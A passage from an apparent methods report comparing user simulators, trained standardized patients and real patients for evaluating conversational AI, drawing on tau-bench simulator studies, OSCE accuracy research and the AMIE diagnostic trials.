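| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Success rates, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

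DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, and it fell short of people mainly in style and in its ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest index scores but the best outcome calibration, so the index alone is a poor guide for an evaluator who wants realistic success rates.

Even Claude's result does not prove that it can stand in for people. Two groups of people also differed, by 0.081 on average, but chance could produce a difference of about that size with only a few dozen tasks at each level of difficulty. The simulators' results were averages over three runs, so chance should have affected them less, and an error of the same size may reflect a larger real difference.

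The human success rate may overstate how often ordinary customers would succeed. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and had avoided inventing facts, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. This filter removes spam, but it may also remove some confused or careless customers, whom a polite simulator fails to represent.

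People were also unreliable judges of whether the system had succeeded. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues argue that the check misses much of what matters to users, which is partly true, since some tasks have more than one acceptable solution. But customers cannot see the database, so some may have left satisfied without noticing that the system had changed the wrong item. Evaluators should therefore keep customers' opinions separate from the results of the database check.

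### A prompt that made the simulator less faithful

The obvious way to try to correct these differences is to describe them to the simulator. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
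|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index (higher is better) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and volunteered less information at the start, as intended. But its uncertainty rose to about twice the human level, and it expressed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment had only 50 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that prompting can never work. The experiment shows that a prompt written to fix several habits can make success rates match those with people less closely, so an evaluator has to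 check a revised simulator against people again.

### Results by dialect and age

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an older system, GPT-4o, on the retail tasks of *τ-bench*. They first changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate over all 115 tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

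For the comparison with people, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both customer and tested system. They then chose three tasks that had succeeded in none of the five runs, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to five, for a total of 18. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these. The calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|$$

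where *i* is one of the six difficulty levels, *s* is the success rate at that level with people or with the simulator, and *w* is the level's share of the human conversations. The results here are in percentage points.

US participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 15.1. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and reported the two groups separately.

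| Age | Standard American English: success | Calibration error | African American Vernacular English: success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50.0%, almost the same as the rate for all speakers of Standard American English. The calibration error for these speakers was still 11.7, because the simulator underestimated success at some levels of difficulty and overestimated it at others, and the errors cancelled out in the average. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the average was also off by more than ten points.

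The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The tested system more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%). Race and dialect always went together in this sample, so the study cannot show that wording alone caused the gap. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in each of the others, so its figures are the least certain.

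Among people aged 18 to 34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance. The calibration errors were 18.9 in India, 15.6 in Kenya and 17.6 in Nigeria, all larger than the error for young speakers of Standard American English.

The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone and 24.5% to the tested system alone. With the simulator, they attributed 40.0% to the user and 48.9% to the system. A developer who read only the simulated failures would focus on the system's mistakes in carrying out requests and might overlook how often people misunderstand a task or state only part of it.

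### Whether simulators make tasks look too easy or too hard

The two *τ-bench* studies seem to disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made the tested system look too good. Seshadri and colleagues found the same for moderately difficult tasks, where success was 60% in simulation but 39.0% with US participants. On the hardest tasks, however, the simulator made the system look worse than it was, with success at 0% in simulation and 30.8% with the same participants.

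The choice of tasks accounts for part of the disagreement. Selecting three tasks at each level fixed the simulated average at 50%, although the same simulator averaged 67.8% on the full retail set. Three of the 18 tasks always failed in simulation, probably a far larger share than in the full benchmark. People can't score below 0% on those tasks, so any difference must be an underestimate by the simulator. The full benchmark contains more easy tasks, on which overestimates count for more. Even in this sample, US participants as a whole did slightly worse than the simulator.

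Chance also contributes, through an effect called regression to the mean. A task that fails in five runs may be possible but unlucky, and it will tend to do better when someone tries it again. Suppose that tasks' true success rates with the simulator are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If a task succeeds *k* times in five runs, its expected true rate is

$$\frac{k+1}{7}$$

For a task with no successes, the expected success rate is 14%, so about 14% of new attempts with the simulator would succeed on the "0%" tasks. That accounts for nearly half of the 30.8% seen with people. If easy tasks are more common than hard ones, the expected rate is higher. For example, if the density of task success rates rises steadily from zero at 0% to its peak at 100%, with an average of 67%, the expected rate is 25%, which would explain most of the human result.

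Later runs in the same study suggest that the lower estimate is closer. If the distribution with more easy tasks were right, the average for the 18 tasks should have risen from 50% to about 56% in a second run. Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with four altered prompts, one that limited politeness and three that gave the customer a name and city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The averages were 46.7%, 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8%, or 50.3% overall. The altered prompts could have hidden a rise, so only new runs with the original prompt would show which estimate is right. Individual tasks were unstable, since 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level when the prompt limited politeness.

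Faulty tasks may explain some of the rest. According to the software company Future AGI, a 2026 version of the benchmark includes more than 75 task fixes, some of which removed incorrect expected actions or clarified ambiguous instructions. A simulator that always misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way will fail every time, while people read it in different ways and some get it right.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the result for the moderately difficult tasks. If true success rates are spread evenly, a task with three successes in five runs has an expected true rate of 57%, still far above the 39.0% observed with people. This is better evidence that the simulator made tasks too easy, although it rests on only three tasks.

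The calibration error has the same weakness as the difficulty levels. If the true success rates were evenly spread, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still have an expected error of about 8.6 points, because the simulated success rates come from the same five runs used to sort the tasks. Evaluators should compare the reported 15.1 with a figure like this, not with zero. They can avoid the problem by sorting tasks with one set of runs and comparing people with a new set. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by sorting tasks by the average over all 31 simulators.

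Each study had people test only one customer service system, so neither shows whether simulators would rank several systems in the wrong order. In SimulatorArena, simulated students ranked nine mathematics tutors almost exactly as people did.

### Customers who decide not to buy

A participant in *τ-bench* receives a task and tries to complete it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied people who were free to refuse. It used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their children, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment.

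Chen had a simulator write the parent's next message at up to three points in each of 374 real conversations, giving it the parent's profile and the conversation up to that point. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

Simulated messages averaged 0.09 points higher on the scale than real ones for parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 points higher for parents who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Where one real parent replied "Busy", the simulator asked "How much?" After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. Testing a sales system on these simulated customers would make its pitches look more effective than they are.

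Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or brief. The average error for non-buyers fell from 0.40 to 0.10, but buyers now seemed too reluctant, with an error of −0.19. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other and that prompting cannot solve the problem.

That conclusion is too strong, because a real parent knows things the simulator doesn't, such as whether the family can afford the service. Suppose half the parents with the same profile and conversation will eventually pay. A simulator that reproduced this mixture perfectly would still seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The instructed simulator shows this pattern, and its errors average about 0.02 when weighted by the real share of buyers (28%), compared with 0.31 under the original prompt.

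Chen provides good evidence that simulators are too engaged by default, but not that instructions fail to correct this. An evaluator can give the simulator the missing knowledge by recording in the case file whether the customer is willing to buy and what would make them leave. The proportions of willing buyers and of each reason for leaving should come from real customers.

The study has other limits. A model assigned all the positions on the scale, and the data cover one service in one country. Chen compared only messages that real customers sent, so the results do not include the moment when someone stops replying.

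### People who check less after answering questions

Being asked questions can change what people do next, even when they answer every one. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation immediately. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit their answer but would arrive after the deadline.

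| Measure | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations whose error the person pointed out | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they also accepted more faulty recommendations. The difference in how often people pointed out the error could be due to chance. Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic.

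Zheng and colleagues put the same number of errors into both conditions. In practice, good questions should reduce errors, so the experiment does not show that asking does more harm than good. If people accept 39% of faulty recommendations without questions and 52% with them, asking must cut the number of faulty recommendations by more than a quarter (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75) for people to accept fewer of them. This assumes that the acceptance rates stay the same as errors become rarer, and it ignores the benefit of recommendations that suit people better.

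The participants had only their payment at stake and might check more carefully before renting a real apartment. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of being asked questions from that of receiving a recommendation that matches one's stated preferences. Either way, a test that ends when the system makes its recommendation will miss the change. To measure it, the evaluator has to include some wrong recommendations and let people decide whether to act on them.

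## Trained human patients and how simulators compare with them

The people in the Oxford trial read a scenario and improvised the rest. Medical schools need more consistent performances, because two students who take the same exam should see a patient who behaves the same way. In 1964, Howard Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson of the University of Southern California described the forerunner of today's standardized patients, a "programmed patient", who was a person trained to imitate a neurological illness so that teachers could assess how students interviewed and examined patients.

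### Writing and learning a role

Trained human patients work from a case file, under rules similar to those of a well-built simulator. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, trained lay people telephoned Dutch out-of-hours medical centres with seven scripted problems. Each scenario gave the caller's personal details, the medical problem, the caller's situation (such as feeling anxious) and the answers to a set of obligatory questions, which the caller gave only if asked. A separate panel of general practitioners judged the scenarios realistic and agreed that the obligatory questions were enough to decide how urgent each problem was. The panel also agreed on the right advice, which was self-care for four cases and an appointment the same evening for three. Evaluators of AI systems can use the same check to establish which questions matter before the test begins.

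Trainers often teach actors the facts of a case separately from the patient's manner. *Cross-cultural adaptation of the 4-Habits Coding Scheme into French* describes how 20 drama students and actors learned seven consultation scenarios at a university in Grenoble. Two clinicians taught each scenario in two-hour sessions, and an improvisation teacher then trained the actors in nine personality types to combine with the scenarios. Some simulator designers also settle the facts first and add the style later.

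Another way to keep a role constant is to give it to one person. In *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, the same experienced actor played an older patient for every doctor. His script gave detailed instructions on the patient's background, behaviour and questions, and he rehearsed with a pilot consultation. Using one actor removes differences between actors, but it also makes the results depend on his performance.

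### The multi-station exam

Most standardized patients work in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in Scotland in 1975. Candidates rotate through timed stations, each with an actor portraying a different case. The task at a station may be to take a history, examine the patient, interpret results or give advice, according to *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025).

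An examiner usually marks a checklist of specific actions, such as asking about jaw pain, and may add an overall rating. The checklist makes marking more consistent, but a candidate can score points by asking everything on a memorized list. The overall rating can reward asking fewer, better questions, but it depends more on the examiner's judgement. Scores for AI systems have the same trade-off.

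### Visits that clinicians don't expect

Exam candidates know they are being watched, so researchers study clinicians' ordinary work by sending them standardized patients unannounced. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, four such patients visited each of the Chinese health centres studied, two with symptoms of unstable angina and two with symptoms of asthma. They saw whichever doctor an ordinary patient would have seen, wore hidden recorders, paid the fees and bought every medicine the doctor prescribed. Trained postgraduate students then used the recordings to complete a survey about each visit, so the researchers could score the doctors' questions as well as their treatment.

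The method fails if clinicians recognize the actors. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found that three of the studies it covered measured detection and reported low rates. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten college students with no medical training spent a week learning to present either hives or a child's diarrhoea to online doctors. No doctor voiced suspicion, so the researchers put the detection rate at zero, but a doctor may have doubts and say nothing. Asking doctors afterwards which patients they suspected would give a better estimate, especially if the researchers also counted how often the doctors suspected real patients.

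Standardized patients often fill in the checklist from memory, so their accuracy also needs checking. In 2002, Jeff Luck and John Peabody compared the checklists from 40 visits to Californian clinics with independent scoring of hidden recordings, and the two agreed on 91% of items. In earlier work, Peabody, Luck and colleagues found that doctors scored lower when they were assessed from medical records than when they were assessed by standardized patients, partly because doctors don't write down everything they do. An evaluator who relied on records would therefore count some questions as missed when the doctor had asked them.

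A typed conversation with an AI system leaves a complete transcript, so the actor's memory matters much less, but the actor still has to portray the case correctly.

### Errors in human portrayal

Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, checked how accurately actors played patients in a real exam. They filmed four stations of a ten-station OSCE in Alberta that helped decide which foreign-trained doctors could enter residency. The 142 candidates took the exam in four parallel tracks, each with its own actors, so the four stations used 16 actors, all of whom had worked in a high-stakes exam before. Two physicians watched six encounters with each actor and marked whether each behaviour on a list was present, partly present or absent.

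The published shares of fully accurate behaviour are low and vary widely between actors. They range from 14% to 61% for actors playing a man with chest pain, 33% to 63% for a woman with acute abdominal pain, 40% to 58% for a daughter worried about her father's memory, and 48% to 64% for a teenager asking for contraception. Baig and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tamblyn and colleagues that found 93.4% accuracy.

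The low totals are misleading because some items on the list describe mistakes, such as giving information without being asked. The totals count a "yes" on these items as accurate and correct silence as a failure. In the memory case, five of the nine items describe mistakes. If silence counts as correct, the four actors' scores rise to between 87% and 96%. The totals for the chest pain case have a different fault. For three of the four actors, they don't match the counts for the individual items.

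The individual items are more useful. This table covers the woman with abdominal pain, who has an ectopic pregnancy (the embryo has implanted outside the womb). It shows the number of encounters, out of six, in which each actor clearly displayed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave details of the main complaint unasked | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
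| Gave gynaecological history unasked | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Had facial expressions that suited the history | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Screamed when the examiner released deep pressure | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

One trainer had prepared all four actors. Candidates who met the first actor usually had to ask for the gynaecological history, which is central to this diagnosis, while those who met the third were always told it without asking. The third actor over-disclosed despite her training, which would distort a comparison of two AI systems if one met the first actor and the other met the third. In the published totals, she is the most accurate of the four, at 63%. Counting her unprompted disclosures as errors lowers her score to 52%, behind the first two actors at 68% and 70%.

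Some of the apparent errors may not be the actors' fault. The cameras didn't always show the patient clearly, and an actor playing the teenager could hardly discuss the character's fear that her mother would find out about her boyfriend if the candidate never raised the subject. But camera angles can't explain why one actor volunteered a history that another withheld.

Accuracy can also change during the day. Tamblyn and colleagues found that portrayal was least accurate at the start, improved by the fourth to sixth encounter and declined after the seventh to tenth. Baig and colleagues found no such effect, but they could have missed a modest one because each actor had only six encounters. Evaluators can guard against such an effect by randomizing the order in which each actor tests the systems.

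These results set a fairer standard for simulators than perfection, and an evaluator can audit both kinds of patient by the same rules.

### How actors, cases and raters affect a score

A single station gives a poor estimate of ability, because a doctor or AI system that handles headaches well may handle rashes badly. The score also depends on which actor played the patient and who marked the encounter. If these effects are independent, the standard error of an average score is

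$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_r}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation caused by differences between cases (*c*), actors (*a*) or raters (*r*), and *n* is the number of each. Suppose that the standard deviations are 15 points for cases, 6 for actors and 4 for raters, and that every station has its own rater.

| Number of cases | Error with a new actor for each case | Error with one actor for all cases |
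|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3 points | 9.8 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 7.8 points |
| 25 | 3.3 points | 6.8 points |

With ten cases and ten actors, adding a second rater at every station reduces the error only from 5.3 points to 5.2. Adding 15 more cases, each with a new actor, reduces it to 3.3. Examiners therefore usually gain more from adding stations than from adding raters. The last column shows why one reliable actor isn't enough. If that person tends to be too helpful, this affects every case they play, however many there are.

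In a comparison of two AI systems, some of this error cancels out if each actor plays the same case for both. The actor shouldn't know which system is which, and the order should be random. Even with this pairing, the evaluator needs many cases, because one system may be better at some illnesses and the other at others.

A simulator makes extra cases cheap, but if one simulator plays them all, the evaluator is in the situation shown in the last column, and even a thousand runs will not average out that simulator's tendencies.

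### Students who interviewed both

In a study from Chiba University Hospital in Japan, Yanagita and Uehara (2026) had 48 medical students interview both a simulator running on GPT-4o and a human standardized patient, in random order and at least three days apart. Each student covered the same two cases, depression and appendicitis, with each. Two specialists scored the interviews on items from a standard rating form for clinical skills.

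The average total score was 23.9 with the human and 22.7 with the simulator. The difference of 1.24 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 1.9) is about 0.7 of a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores for history taking and overall competence were both higher with the human. Students reported similar satisfaction and rapport with the two, but more active engagement in history taking with the simulator.

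The students spoke to the human and typed to the simulator. The trial therefore tested only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effect of typing from that of the simulator.

| Patient | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 22.7 |

If students had also had a typed chat with the human, a score of 22.7 would have meant that typing explained the whole difference, and a score of 23.9 would have meant that the simulator did. Yanagita and Uehara suggest that the text format and the missing nonverbal cues may have contributed to the difference.

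Other evidence makes this plausible. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) tested AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI, with patient actors by video and by text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the actors gave AMIE 0.84 by video and 0.76 by text for making them feel at ease. They also rated its politeness and listening a little lower by text, though those differences could be due to chance. The medium can therefore affect how people judge an interviewer. But we can't tell from patients' ratings of an AI system's manner how much of the 1.24 points in Japan came from typing.

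The trial's two conditions also differed in other ways. A physician played the human patient and probably understood the students' questions better than a lay actor would. That physician also gave feedback after each interview, while students who used the simulator got feedback only after both cases, so advice on the first human case could have improved the second. The raters could presumably tell which condition they were scoring, because one produced videos and the other chat logs. The result is good evidence that these two ways of running an exam produce different scores, but weak evidence about why.

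*Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the patients' replies instead of the students' scores. Its simulator, EasyMED, classifies what a question is asking for, then retrieves the matching fact from the record and phrases it in the patient's manner. Another component gives the student feedback at the end. The researchers built a benchmark of 58 cases in 14 specialties from two Chinese training books for standardized patients. Each simulator received the same doctor's questions in the same order, and the researchers scored its replies on eight criteria.

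| Patient | Overall | Controlled disclosure | Natural language | Demeanour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 97.3 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| EasyMED | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt | 95.0 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o with one prompt | 89.5 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 90.6 |

The human reference here is a set of printed dialogues from the training books. Zhang and colleagues describe them as authentic exchanges, but editors of such books have reason to choose tidy examples, and the actors in Alberta show that live performances are less tidy. So a score of 97 means EasyMED's replies are about as good as a textbook's. EasyMED scores higher than the human reference on natural language, perhaps because the raters liked fluent replies or because the printed ones were stiff.

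The fixed questions make the comparison fair, but they also mean the simulators never had to deal with a tested system that asked vague questions, repeated itself or tried to extract the whole history at once. The benchmark is also weak evidence about which prompting methods work. Zhang and colleagues write that telling Gemini to reason step by step lowered its score for controlled disclosure, but their table shows the score rising from 96.0 to 96.6.

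The EasyMED study then tested the system in teaching. It recruited 20 medical students, excluded some for scheduling conflicts or anomalous scores, and analysed 14. Seven trained with EasyMED for two weeks and then with human patients for two weeks, and the other seven trained in the reverse order.

| Group | Before training | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyMED first | 70.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
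| Human patients first | 69.8 | 82.0 | 85.2 |

The study is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods taught about equally well. In the first two weeks, the EasyMED group gained 3.3 points more than the other group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points fewer to 12 points more. The second half adds little evidence because both groups had already made most of their progress. Excluding students for anomalous scores could also have changed the result in either direction.

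### Good for teaching, unproven for measurement

A simulator can be good for teaching even if it isn't a good measuring instrument. Students can practise asking about jaw pain with a simulated patient who sometimes mentions it too early, and a teacher can point out what they forgot. A patient who is too polite may even help beginners by letting them concentrate on the medical questions. But when an evaluator compares two AI systems, a patient who mentions jaw pain too early gives credit to a system that didn't ask about it.

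A simulator that reproduces curt, confused and evasive patients in the right proportions may be excellent for measurement but discouraging for a student in the first week of training. It may also give the student no feedback.

Evidence that students learn from a simulator or enjoy it doesn't validate it for testing AI systems. To validate it, an evaluator would have several systems interview both standardized patients and simulators, using the same case files and medium, and check whether the systems' scores and ranking agree. Neither study did this, since students asked the questions in one and the other's benchmark took its questions from a book. The Japanese trial is still a reason for caution, because the same people earned different scores with the two kinds of patient.

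### AMIE against doctors, with actors as patients

AMIE has been tested with simulators, actors and real patients. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) trained the first version partly on conversations with itself. In each round, AMIE played both doctor and patient in 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. It also played a critic, which was given the correct diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. Because the simulated patients talked like AMIE, it was essential to test it with people.

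Tu and colleagues tested the AI system AMIE with 149 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. Patient actors held typed consultations with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26.

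The study shares the strengths of the OSCE, with fixed facts, many cases and a human standard for comparison. Its main weakness is again that the consultations were typed. AMIE was built for text chat, while the doctors were used to seeing or hearing their patients, and Tu and colleagues warn that the setting doesn't represent normal practice. The result therefore shows that AMIE did better than these doctors at typed consultations with actors, not that it is a better diagnostician in general.

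In the later video study, both AMIE and the doctors talked to the actors by video, and the actors rated them almost equally. AMIE scored 0.89 for politeness and the doctors 0.88. For making the patient feel at ease, the scores were 0.84 and 0.82, and both scored 0.87 for listening. The system, doctors and cases had all changed since 2024, so the closing of the gap can't be attributed to video alone. But having to type may explain much of the doctors' poor ratings for manner in the first study.

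*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) changed the task instead. A restricted version of AMIE gathered the history and left the medical advice to a supervising physician. The researchers compared it with two groups under the same restrictions, one of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The restrictions were less familiar to the clinicians, who normally explain and advise as they go. AMIE again did better than the clinicians, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which then tested the system in a clinic.

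### AMIE with real patients

The clinic was a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. Brodeur and colleagues analysed the 98 patients who kept their appointments. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* that October.

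A supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician would stop the conversation if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if the patient became very distressed by it, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

No supervisor stopped any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. But the preprint describes three conversations in which the supervisor added a remark, one of them to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation lay in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations in the published version. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients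 before GPs* adds that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis on AMIE's list had made the patient anxious.

To judge AMIE's diagnoses, three physicians who hadn't seen its output reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and in the top seven in 90%.

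These figures may be too high, because AMIE could influence the diagnosis that served as the reference. The treating doctors received its list of possible diagnoses before the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so a doctor who adopted a suggestion from the list could make AMIE look right. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because the doctors followed AMIE or because the conditions without a confirming test were easier to diagnose, but the difference was not statistically significant. Withholding the list until the doctors had written down their own diagnosis would have avoided the problem.

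Physicians who didn't know which were which also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the treating doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had much more information, since they could examine the patient and had access to the medical record and AMIE's conversation. This is a useful comparison of two stages of care, but it can't show whether AMIE or the doctors would ask better questions with the same information.

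The largest gap in the study's design is that it had no comparison group. Every patient talked to AMIE, so nobody knows how similar patients would have fared at the clinic without it. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for the visit in 33 of 44 surveys. But doctors returned only 60 surveys for the 98 visits, and a doctor can find a transcript helpful without reaching a better diagnosis. A trial that randomly assigned patients to AMIE, an ordinary questionnaire or no preparation could measure AMIE's effect.

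The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in those months, so about 7% led to a completed conversation. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and accepted only patients who spoke English as their primary language and had a laptop or desktop computer. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Because no participant needed to go to an emergency department, the study couldn't test whether AMIE would stop asking questions and send someone there. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one, so the results combine two versions.

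### What real patients added

Despite these limits, the study shows things that actors couldn't. Two patients who began a conversation wanted help with something other than the complaint on their chart. Standardized patients open with the complaint in their script, so a test with actors includes this problem only if someone writes it into the case. Supervisors also noticed that older patients often needed much longer, because they typed slowly and had long medical histories and lists of medicines.

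Real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half thought that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect a basic limit of tests with actors. That makes sense for confidentiality, because an actor loses nothing if an invented history leaks. Other ratings could be lower because the task changed. AMIE's instructions left treatment decisions to the doctor, so patients had little reason to rate it highly for involving them in those decisions.

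Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four measures that both groups scored, including empathy and the handling of concerns. An evaluation that used only expert ratings would therefore make AMIE look better than one that also used the patients' ratings.

The study provides less evidence about whether AMIE asked the right questions. The physicians who reviewed the conversations found few faults in the history taking. They gave unfavourable ratings for past medical history in two cases, family history in four and medicines in one. But without a case file, nobody can count the facts that AMIE failed to elicit. A physician reading the transcript can notice that AMIE never asked about an allergy, but not that the patient had a symptom that never came up.

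AMIE's internal notes are a partial substitute. Because the system updates its list of possible diagnoses after each turn, Brodeur and colleagues could use a model to score the list throughout the conversation. After the first turn, the lists were already much more accurate in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones. They improved with more questions in the successful conversations but not in the unsuccessful ones. This resembles comparing a no-question condition with a free conversation, and it suggests that some of AMIE's success came from the patient's opening message. The comparison is imperfect because AMIE wrote those early lists while planning to ask more questions, and it might have reasoned differently if it had to answer at once.

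Brodeur and colleagues write in the published paper, as quoted by Hits Radio, that the evidence on AMIE "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners, made the related point that a study with a doctor supervising every conversation can't show how safe the chatbot would be without one. The study does show that patients like these could complete the conversations, that many doctors found the results useful, and that close supervision was workable on this scale.

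### Choosing among the three

The cost of using either people or software is easy to underestimate. *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* measures it in working hours, including time spent coaching the actors for the exam and their time on the day. A simulator avoids most of those hours, but people still have to write the cases and check its replies. With real patients, the largest expense may be clinical supervision. In Boston, every conversation took up a physician's time, in addition to the doctor's appointment that followed.

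| | Simulators | Standardized patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each extra conversation; writing and checking cases takes experts' time | Training and pay for actors, and usually experts to score each conversation | Recruitment, consent, supervision and follow-up |
| Repeatability | Thousands of runs of the same case; wording varies, and a new model version can change behaviour | The same case many times; actors differ and may tire | No two patients are alike, and nobody can repeat a first conversation |
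| Control of the facts | High with a structured case file and checks on each reply; much lower with a single prompt | High for scripted facts, but actors also volunteer information | None; even the final diagnosis may be uncertain |
| Realism | Often too clear, patient and cooperative | Human speech and reactions, but no illness and little at stake | Real symptoms, worries and consequences, though volunteers may be unusual |
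| Claims it supports | One system gathers more information or reaches better outcomes than another on these cases with this simulator | A system does better or worse than another, or than clinicians, with trained people on these cases | The system is workable and acceptable under the supervision used; with a suitable comparison group, whether it helps patients |

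## Correcting simulated results with human conversations, and reporting them

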